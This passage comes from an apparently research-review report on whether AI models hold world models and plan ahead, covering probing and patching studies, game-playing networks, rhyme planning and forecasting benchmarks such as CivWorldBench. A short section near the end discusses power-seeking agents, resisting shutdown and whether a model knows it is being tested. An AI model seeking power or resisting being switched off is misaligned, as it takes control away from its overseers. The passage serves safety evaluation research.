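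A model can also represent something without using it, and researchers test for this by changing its activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that lead to different outputs and copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the second run's output shifts towards the first's, the copied activation affects the output. In steering, they average the activations for many prompts of each of two kinds, then add a multiple of the difference between the averages to the model's activations as it generates text. In ablation, they set an activation to zero.

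In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) got very different results from probing and patching. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for another sentence that introduced an animal. Before Llama-3 8B wrote a word, a small probe could predict which of four common animals it would choose, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at nearly every layer. They then replaced the activations of the prompt's last token, at all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept the original one.

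Little in the stories required the models to choose an animal early, since a description like "small, curious" would suit many animals besides a fox. A model might also have stored its choice at several tokens, in which case patching one would leave the others intact. A failed patch is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

### Othello-GPT's board

Othello-GPT is the best-known case of a world model that researchers have both read and edited. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs in a line between it and another disc of its own colour, so a square can change colour many times during a game. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes training a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing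 it a board.

Probes could nevertheless recover the whole board from the network's activations. The researchers then changed the activations to match a different board, such as one with a disc flipped, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

The probes in that study were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the probe itself might have computed the board state. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely settled this by showing that a linear probe is enough if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. These labels suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

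Garg's reanalysis shows how much the labels matter. The floor here uses the record of who placed each disc and ignores all flips. With the labels "black" and "white", the floor got 80% of the squares right and the linear probe got only 74%. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the floor got 81% and the linear probe got 99%, recovering 92% of the headroom. The network does track flips, but a researcher who tried only black and white could have concluded that it didn't.

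Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama-2, on Othello and found similar board features in all of them. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one version of the rules. Using one version's probe to edit boards in another worked about as well as using that other version's own probe, even when the two probes were only moderately similar. Similarity between representations is therefore a poor guide to whether they have the same effect. Li and colleagues found that editing a single layer of Othello-GPT works, but editing several works better. They attribute this to many layers building the board and using it at the same time.

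A board probe measures one kind of fidelity, how well the network represents the present state. To represent the board correctly, the network must apply the flipping rule to the moves so far. But the probe doesn't show whether the network could predict the result of a move not yet played, or handle positions that rarely came up in its training games. Behavioural tests, such as the inductive bias probe and adversarial move sequences, are better at finding such failures.

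Planning ahead also couldn't have improved Othello-GPT's predictions, because every legal move in its training games was equally likely. Othello-GPT is therefore an example of a trained network that has an accurate model of its small world but wouldn't predict any better by planning.

### Lookahead in chess and Sokoban

Looking ahead can help networks trained to win games. To show that a network does look ahead, researchers usually use a probe to find a representation of a future decision, then intervene to check that the network relies on it. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes this method.

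*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) did this with the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess engine, on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. Patching the squares where future moves would land had unusually large effects on the current move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can use information about the board up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though both depend heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override lookahead.

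In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game. A linear probe could predict the direction of box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy.

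They also edited the activations to make each probe read a different future, and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. In the "best case" column, an edit counts as successful if it worked for any of several alternative futures.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (out of 100) | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86 | 49% | 83% |
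| Direction of the agent | 72 | 7% | 21% |
| Which box comes next | 74 | 6% | 15% |
| Which target comes next | 54 | 5% | 13% |

Three of the four probes could predict the future to some extent, but using them to edit the network's activations had little effect on it. In at least one case, this was partly due to a flaw in the probe. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that groups of activations, which they call path channels, hold the plan directly, with at least one channel for each direction of movement. Editing the agent's path channels worked in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits using the older probe, which also picked up activations that only correlated with the plan.

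The length of the plan depends on how much the network computes before it acts. Six extra steps of computation at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points and made the plan longer and more accurate. The network had also learned to walk in circles before pushing a box, which gave it more time to compute. The 2024 study found little sign that the network compares several complete plans and picks the best, so it may refine a single plan instead.

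### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Language models write one token at a time. A model could still choose a later word in advance and fit the earlier words to it, which Hanna and Ameisen call latent planning. Their definition requires an internal representation of the later word that has two effects:

- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write that word later.
- **Backward planning.** The representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

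For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This is not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" next with or without that representation.

Their main test uses the choice between "a" and "an". A model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose the article before it writes "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. All five did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. The two smallest models never chose "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

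To find out why, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, extra networks that break part of a model's computation into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. Before the 14B model wrote the article, features for "accountant" were active, and these activated others that promote "an". Setting the planned word's features to zero made the correct article less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made the correct article more likely. Almost all of this effect was in the "an" cases, where the model has to produce the less common article. Boosting random features didn't help.

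Intermediate features matter in how the features for "accountant" promote "an". When the researchers boosted the "accountant" features while preventing all others from responding, the effect became much weaker, and the change did harm as often as good. The 4B and 8B models had some of the same mechanism, but they had fewer active planning features when they failed. A Spanish version, with "el" and "la", worked poorly at every model size, and the researchers found few planning features there.

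Planning further ahead was rarer. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets and had them write the second lines. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually began the line with little planning, then looked back near the end for the sound it had to match. When the researchers suppressed the features for that sound and boosted those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

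However, the words before the new rhyme didn't prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without the change, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished each line. It succeeded about equally often with either line. The larger models did sometimes set up a short phrase, such as "in the night", but the researchers found features for this in only a small minority of couplets.

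*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that write similar couplets in different ways. In earlier research, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line described a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which normally ended in "a starving rabbit". Suppressing the rabbit features made the line end in "a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

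Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answered the same prompt with a line ending in "habit". Its features for that word had no effect until just before it wrote the word, so Nainani and colleagues concluded that it was improvising. A test based only on the finished couplets would have missed this difference.

Gemma-2-2B did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires a "1" near the end of the command. Eight tokens before the "1", the model wrote a comma, partly because features for the "1" were already active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. The same model switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next. It would be hard to give such a model a single planning horizon.

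### Rhymes that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for rhyme plans in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They focused on the line break, the last token before the model starts the second line.

They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average, and tested them on 200 more. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. In couplets they did much better, and the line break held more information about the rhyme than the first token of the new line. The difference grew with model size, from 11 percentage points in Gemma-3-1B to 38 in Gemma-3-27B.

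Ma and Rui then patched activations between pairs of prompts, such as one whose first line ended in "fright" and one whose first line ended in "fear". They counted how often the second line rhymed with the donor's word. These are some of the results from patching every layer at once:

| Model | Patch at the first line's last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
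| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B kept relying on the first line's last word, although a probe could read the rhyme at the line break in both models. An evaluator who used only a probe would have concluded that all three models had planned the rhyme. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

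In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Patching the path through these five heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing the whole activation at the best single layer.

The patching used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions per pair, but the difference between 67% and at most 7% in every other model is too large to be chance. It is less certain that Gemma-3-27B plans in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. Its activations at the line break might encode only the sound to match, and Ma and Rui didn't test whether the model chooses the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. They also note that the model might respond to information inserted at the line break even if it doesn't normally read that information there.

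### How far ahead the prompt's computation reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure how lookahead changes with distance. They object that a probe is itself a trained model, so its score partly reflects what the probe can learn. Instead, they compared activations with each other. They compressed all of a model's activations on the prompt into a code $A$, chosen from a limited set, and the activation that determines a later token into another code $B$. They then calculated the mutual information,

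$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is zero if the codes are independent and rises the more one code narrows down the other.

They trained small models from scratch on several tasks. One was an artificial grammar, in which nearby tokens largely determine what can come next. There the prompt's code shared the most information with the first new token, and only about a fifth as much with the token ten places later. In another task, the prompt listed, in random order, the connections between numbered points, and the model had to write a route from point 1 to point 2, such as 1, 11, 8, 2. On this task the shared information stayed high for later points. On short routes it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, as if the model were working backwards from the goal.

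Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, which shared no intermediate points. When a model found one correct route, its activations on the prompt also contained information about the other. On short routes, the activations shared six to eight times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio fell to between 1.4 and 1.9.

The same study varied how far ahead the training objective reached by training models with the same architecture to predict either only the next token or several tokens at once. Predicting several raised accuracy on long routes from 60% to 85%, but it spread the shared information only slightly more evenly along the route. Across all the tasks, there was no consistent difference between the two kinds of training. This is fairly close to an experiment on the horizon of an agent's objective, except that the models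 were learning to predict text, not to earn distant rewards.

Mutual information between a model's activations on the prompt and its later activations doesn't show that the model planned in advance. The prompt contains the whole network of points, so the model could look up each point only when it needed it, as Llama-3.1-70B did with its rhymes, and the two sets of activations would still share information. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues accept that their metric doesn't measure planning directly, and they use it only for comparisons within one task.

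### Tokens, moves and days

These studies measure lookahead in tokens or moves, which don't convert into days. For example, a computer can carry out a 50-move Sokoban plan in seconds. Lookahead is closest to search depth and doesn't show how much weight a network gives to distant results.

A network's plan may contain nothing like a discount factor, even when researchers can read the plan in detail. In the Sokoban game studied by Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so a longer path was worth less. Yet they found that the activations holding the plan don't get weaker as the path gets longer. The network still tends to choose the shorter path because the plan spreads a few squares at a time from the boxes and the targets, and a short path connects first. The researchers were able to use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

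Agents also do much of their planning in writing, and the harness may keep those notes for later steps. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested agents in a small file system where some files were locked. The agent was sometimes told that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work that out from the history. Qwen3-8B violated a lock in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it did no written reasoning, compared with about 2% when it reasoned in writing before each command.

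When the model was asked about the locks without being allowed to reason, its answers only partly predicted its actions. It tended to give outdated answers after a lock had changed, and even an accurate table of the locks didn't help as much as its own reasoning. When Mouseli and Moayedi inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent followed that reasoning rather than its own history. An evaluator who examined only the activations before the reasoning began could misjudge what the agent would believe about the files and what it would do. Reading the reasoning is easier, but the reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation behind an action.

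The methods also take a lot of compute to apply to large models. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (November 2026) mainly studies a model with 8 billion parameters that handles images and text. Finding the attention heads that mattered for one part of one task meant patching each of the model's 1,152 heads on 200 pairs of inputs, or 230,400 patches. Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders covered models only up to 14 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and outsiders usually can't inspect their activations. Since planning increased with size in Qwen-3, results from small models probably understate what the largest can do.

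### A plan and a world model in the same network

None of these studies scores a set of networks separately on fidelity and planning horizon, so they can't show how the two vary across networks. The Sokoban study comes closest to showing both in one system. The connections between the network's path channels encode how each move changes a box's position, and negative signals from walls keep impossible moves out of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model, but they didn't score its fidelity.

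The connections that encode moves, which are part of this network's world model, also extend its plan. When the researchers strengthened those connections by a factor of 1.4, the network could keep longer paths stable and solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 levels. They increased its planning depth without retraining it, but did so by changing part of its world model.

Another of Hanna and Ameisen's tests separates prediction from lookahead in language models, on a very small scale. The models read that some animals were present and that some then left, and had to write "is" or "are" followed by the number remaining. When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the correct number. When the smallest models had to choose the verb themselves, they always chose "are", which led to sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could predict how many animals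 would remain but didn't use that prediction one word earlier to choose the verb.

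## Testing world-model fidelity from behaviour

An evaluator without access to a model's activations can still ask it for predictions and check them. A system can make predictions without having goals, so its score shouldn't depend on its planning horizon. But a model can answer nearly every ordinary question correctly and still fail on a new task or in an unusual situation.

### Giving a trained model a new task

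A network could predict legal Othello moves from rules of thumb, without relying on the whole board. To test for this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked at how a trained model generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. They call their test an inductive bias probe, because a model's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways and not others. For Othello it works as follows:

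1. The tester decides what counts as the state of the world. Here it is the board position, which several different sequences of moves can produce.
2. The tester gives every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the model on 100 labelled sequences.
3. The fine-tuned model labels new sequences.
4. The tester repeats this with 100 different sets of labels.

The labels are random, so there is no right answer for a position outside the training examples. But a model that relies on the board should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same position, and should often give different labels to different positions. If $\hat m(x)$ is the model's label for sequence $x$ and $\phi(x)$ is the position it leads to, the two scores are

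$$\text{respects state} = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$
$$\text{distinguishes state} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big).$$

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores, one for respecting state and one for distinguishing between states, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model needs to do well on both, because a model that labels every input 0 respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing.

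In their main experiment, they trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict future positions almost perfectly, even in systems outside its training data. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. For five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different nonsensical formulas, such as $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

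Vafa and colleagues had given the network two of the true forces from each test system, so it only had to learn how the force changes with distance. Without those forces, the test might have been unfair, because a planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's own mass, while the force on it is proportional to that mass. The network also failed on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal which one is heavier. It could predict orbits without having learned the law of gravity, much as Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

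The Othello results are harder to interpret. More than 99% of the trained networks' top predictions were legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while an untrained transformer with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning Othello made the network worse at telling boards apart. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both networks to predict which player had more discs, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The trained network had therefore learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

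Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores did better on three tasks of this kind. They report the sizes of the correlations with accuracy (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96) but not their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes with a minus sign, so networks with higher combined scores did worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from one untrained network with an extreme score, but the correlations stay negative without it. This problem doesn't affect the orbital result, which comes from a comparison with a known law.

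The Othello networks may have relied on which moves were legal next instead of the full board. They were more likely to give two different boards the same label if both allowed the same moves. The networks were originally trained only to predict moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. Linear probes can recover nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT, so a network may hold more information than it uses when it learns a new task.

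### Searching for positions that cause errors

A high accuracy score can also depend on a convenient choice of test situations. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small networks to predict chess moves, then searched for legal games in which the networks would make an illegal move. They call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. There are too many sequences to check them all, but a single illegal move proves a network unsound.

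On games like those in their training data, the networks trained on the largest data sets predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. If errors were independent, a player with 99.98% accuracy would get through 75 moves without an illegal one in about 98.5% of games. The strongest adversary chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It played 1,000 games against each network, starting from openings in the training data. None of the 24 networks was sound, and against those trained on 10 million random games, this adversary forced an illegal move in 97% to 99% of games.

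One network, trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, seemed much more reliable until the researchers replaced the human openings with random legal moves:

| Opening | Games with an illegal move, strongest adversary | Games with an illegal move, random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from human games | just under 40% | 11% |
| 20 random moves | 67% | 24% |
| 40 random moves | 79% | 36% |
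| 60 random moves | 86% | 50% |

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this network had learned to favour a few sensible moves, which are nearly always legal in the positions that people reach. In stranger positions, this habit no longer kept it from choosing illegal moves. Many of the other networks suddenly became unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data.

Another adversary tried to confuse the networks by choosing moves that made a linear probe misread the board. It was much weaker. When it forced an illegal move from a network trained on a large dataset, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe decoded. In those cases, the network held the information it needed to avoid the mistake but didn't use it. The probe covered only the last layer, so the test might have missed ways that earlier layers used the board.

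To run this kind of search, a tester needs a reliable way to recognise errors. In chess, the tester can check moves against the rules, but no equivalent rulebook exists for a hospital or a power grid. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which companies often keep private.

### Predicting the next state in text environments

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models simulate an environment. An agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, and the model has to write what the agent would see next. The study used ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the household and science environments also used in the WorldEvolver work, plus a text adventure, an online shop and a set of software tools.

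| Environment | Exact predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Exact predictions, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (adventure) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | – |

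The consistency ratio comes from a replay test like the one in Diplomacy, but with seven agents. It is the replay success rate divided by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start.

The simulator had a much higher consistency ratio in TextWorld than in WebShop, even though it made fewer exact predictions in TextWorld. Different sentences can describe the same room, so an inexact prediction in TextWorld may do no harm. WebShop's search results are too varied to predict, and wrong predictions send the agent after the wrong products. Starting the simulation with real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

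A good consistency ratio can also hide errors. In ScienceWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 46% of tasks inside the simulation, but its actions succeeded in 58% of replays, because the simulator was wrongly reporting failures.

Fidelity also depended on which agent was acting. The simulators had learned from GPT-4o's behaviour and were often less accurate for weaker agents, which did things that GPT-4o wouldn't. In a smaller ScienceWorld experiment, training on a mixture of four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini wasn't one of the four. An evaluator who tests with only one well-behaved agent could therefore overestimate how well the simulator predicts the effects of unusual behaviour.

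Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a simulator could prevent irreversible mistakes. In WebShop, where buying a product ends the task, they had agents simulate the purchase first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. This is a small version of the guardrail that Bengio and his co-authors propose. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, and the other six agents gained between 1 and 6 percentage points. More checks didn't always help. With a limit of 50, GPT-4-turbo succeeded only 26% of the time, perhaps because repeated checking changed its later behaviour in ways the simulator handled badly.

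### CivWorldBench

In the real world, researchers can't see every hidden cause or run history twice to find out what a decision changed. They can do both in a computer game. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade, form alliances and fight. They generated 475 worlds, each with 3 to 10 computer-controlled civilizations, and asked questions at four points in each. The model being tested reads text reports on the world at three moments and a summary of the events between them. It then answers questions at three levels:

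- Forecasting questions ask for future quantities, such as a civilization's treasury 60 turns later, and for the probability of events such as the capture of a city.
- Questions about hidden facts ask the model to rank civilizations by traits such as aggression, or to work out hidden settings such as how often disasters happen.
- Intervention questions describe an edit to the saved game, such as destroying several cities, and ask how the future would change. The researchers run the game with and without the edit to get the answer. They also ask about placebos, edits that are tiny or irrelevant.

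Their measure of how well a model predicts the size of an effect is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum |\hat d - d|}{\sum |d|},$$

where $d$ is the real effect of an edit and $\hat d$ the predicted one. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. If an edit leads a civilization to learn 4 extra technologies and the model predicts 10, then $C = 1 - 6/4 = -0.5$. The model has the direction right but would have done better by predicting no change.

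A composite score combines all three levels under three conditions: a view of the whole world, the limited view of one civilization, and worlds with different rules. A score of 0 matches simple reference predictions, and 100 is the estimated score of a predictor that knows the entire saved game and how the game works but not its future random events. Among the eleven models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 29, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28. In a separate test on 60 decision points, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 37.

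The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a manual on the game, a programming tool and a way to keep notes. With this help it scored 51 from the same reports. An evaluator who tested only the bare model would have greatly underestimated the fidelity it could reach with a good harness.

The composite scores effect sizes on a scale from −1 to an estimated ceiling of 0.39, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers. A model that always predicted no effect would get 72% of the available marks for effect sizes, and all eleven models scored lower than that with the view of the whole world.

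The order of the models changes from one kind of question to another. These are some of the results with the view of the whole world:

| System | Forecasts of quantities (0 = extending the trend) | Ranking traits | Identifying hidden settings | Direction of effects | Size of effects ($C$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 50% | 44% | 57% | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 50% | 43% | 61% | −0.35 |
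| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 54% | 48% | 65% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 56% | 50% | 63% | −0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.21 | 52% | 47% | 64% | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 56% | 70% | 76% | 0.13 |
| Simple baseline | 0 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 0 |

GLM-5.3 made the best forecasts of the eleven models but ranked traits no better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked traits best, scoring 56%, despite weaker forecasts. That score is better than it looks, because a statistical method with privileged data on the civilizations' behaviour scored only 59%.

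The differences between models in predicting an effect's direction are less convincing. Missing answers count as wrong, and GLM-5.3 had more of them than most models. Among the answers the models gave, accuracy ranged only from 59% to 69%, and most of the confidence intervals overlap.

Across the eleven models, an index of general capability has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the forecasts of quantities, but only 0.07 with the trait rankings and 0.15 with the hidden settings. This is some evidence that inferring hidden facts is a separate skill. But most models were close to chance on traits, so their order may be largely noise, which would also produce a low correlation.

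Nearly all the models did badly on the size of effects because they overreacted, changing their forecasts almost as much for placebos as for real edits. Li, Yu and colleagues had five models write a program to simulate the game before answering. This improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score from −0.53 to −0.24 on a sample of 30 decision points, but the four weaker models did worse.

### One agent with different advisers

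Li, Yu and colleagues tested which kind of fidelity helps with decisions by keeping the acting agent fixed and changing its adviser. The agent, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, controlled one civilization. In 36 worlds it wrote a plan for the next 20 turns and then revised it, either alone or with forecasts and advice from another model. The researchers ran each plan four times. The last column shows the gain in the game's own score over plans the agent revised alone. The other columns show each adviser's score on the benchmark with the whole world in view, as a percentage of the ceiling.

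| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Interventions | Gain from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 26% | 19% | +1.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 20% | 38% | +1.28 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24% | 12% | 20% | +0.19 |
| Kimi K3 | 37% | 3% | 27% | −0.66 |

Kimi K3 was the best forecaster but the least useful adviser. The gains rank in the same order as the scores for hidden facts, but not the scores for interventions, where Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol. Four advisers are far too few to establish a pattern, and the confidence interval for each gain includes zero. Claude Opus 5's advantage over Kimi K3 is statistically clear, at 1.9 points with an interval of 0.6 to 3.5, but the two models also differ in many other ways that could affect their advice.

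In a longer test, over 150 turns in 76 worlds, the agent scored 6.5 points higher with advice from another copy of its own model and 3.3 points higher with advice from Kimi K3, but both differences could be due to chance.

The advisers were better at suggesting plans than at predicting which plan would work. Including their plans raised the score by 2.4 points when the researchers tried all six plans for each world and kept the best. When the researchers instead chose a plan using only an adviser's forecasts, the gain wasn't clearly different from zero for any of the four advisers.

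One game shows how a poor forecaster can still give good advice. The agent had decided to abandon two cities because it thought they were certain to fall. Claude Opus 5 pointed out that they were certain to fall only if the enemy attacked, and suggested stronger defences. The revised plan saved two more cities on average. But Claude Opus 5 had predicted that the original plan would score about 155, and it averaged only 102. The researchers picked this game because the advice had worked. In another game they describe, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended defences against an attack that never came, which lowered the score by 8 points.

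### Forecasting real events

AI systems now forecast real events about as well as skilled people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they led by only 0.26 points in the summer 2026 season. Scores vary so much between questions that a lead this small could easily be due to chance, though the result doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

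Other comparisons gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in September.

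These results are consistent with the low scores on CivWorldBench. No professional forecasters took that test, and they would presumably score well below a ceiling that assumes complete knowledge of the saved game. The real-world questions are also mostly about what will happen, and seldom about what would happen if someone acted differently.

Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that CivWorldBench can stand in for real-world forecasting tests. Its composite score has correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with scores on ForecastBench, FutureEval and a third benchmark, Prophet Arena, each based on four to six models. Its correlation with the general capability index is 0.76, across eleven models. They conclude that CivWorldBench measures something specific to forecasting, but this doesn't follow, because the correlations come from different sets of models. A fairer comparison is how well the composite and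 the general index each match the forecasting scores of the same models:

| Forecasting benchmark | Models | Correlation with CivWorldBench | Correlation with general index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, tournament | 4 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.99 |
| ForecastBench, preliminary | 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prophet Arena | 3 | 0.51 | −0.65 |

The general index did better in three of the four comparisons, and the fourth has only three models. All of these numbers are fragile because there are so few models. The correlation with the ForecastBench tournament ranges from 0.46 to 1.00 depending on which single model is left out, and with four models even a perfect correlation wouldn't be statistically significant. Pooling the benchmarks gives a correlation of 0.73 that is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.009$), so the composite probably tracks forecasting skill, but there is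 no evidence yet that it does so better than a general capability score.

### Which kind of fidelity matters for which danger

Fidelity seems to be several related quantities. The chess networks were nearly perfect on familiar games but unreliable elsewhere, and GLM-5.3 forecast a civilization's growth well but could not tell which civilization was aggressive. An evaluator who already has a general capability score may learn little from testing ordinary forecasting, because the two are closely correlated. Tests of hidden facts, the effects of interventions and behaviour in unfamiliar situations seem more likely to add information.

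One-step predictions in a single technical field matter most to someone making a weapon, because that person can tell the model the result of each step, much as real search results kept errors from building up in the WebShop simulation. A model's rank in a forecasting tournament is therefore a poor guide to this danger.

Accidents depend more on an agent's worst errors than on its average ones. An agent could have an excellent record in ordinary conditions and fail when a storm, a broken sensor or its own earlier mistake puts it in a situation unlike its training. Adversarial searches test for such failures better than average accuracy does, provided evaluators can recognise an error.

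A guardrail like Scientist AI would have to predict what a particular action would change. If it overreacted to harmless edits, as the models in CivWorldBench did, it would block many safe actions, and its operators might raise its threshold for blocking or switch it off.

An agent seeking power would have to infer what people want and predict how they would respond to its actions. The CivWorldBench models were weak at both, but this is limited reassurance. An agent that overestimates the effects of its actions may attempt more, as agent Y does in the break-in example. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the manual and tools also greatly improved its predictions without retraining. None of these tests covered a model's understanding of its own situation, such as whether it was being tested or what its operators would do if it resisted being switched off.

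## Measuring how long a task an AI system can complete

To finish a task, an agent has to choose actions, carry them out and recover from its mistakes, as well as predict what will happen next. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent has a given chance of completing, measures the combined result. It can rise because the model has more knowledge, plans better or makes fewer mistakes, or because the software around it is better.

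### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the calculation works:

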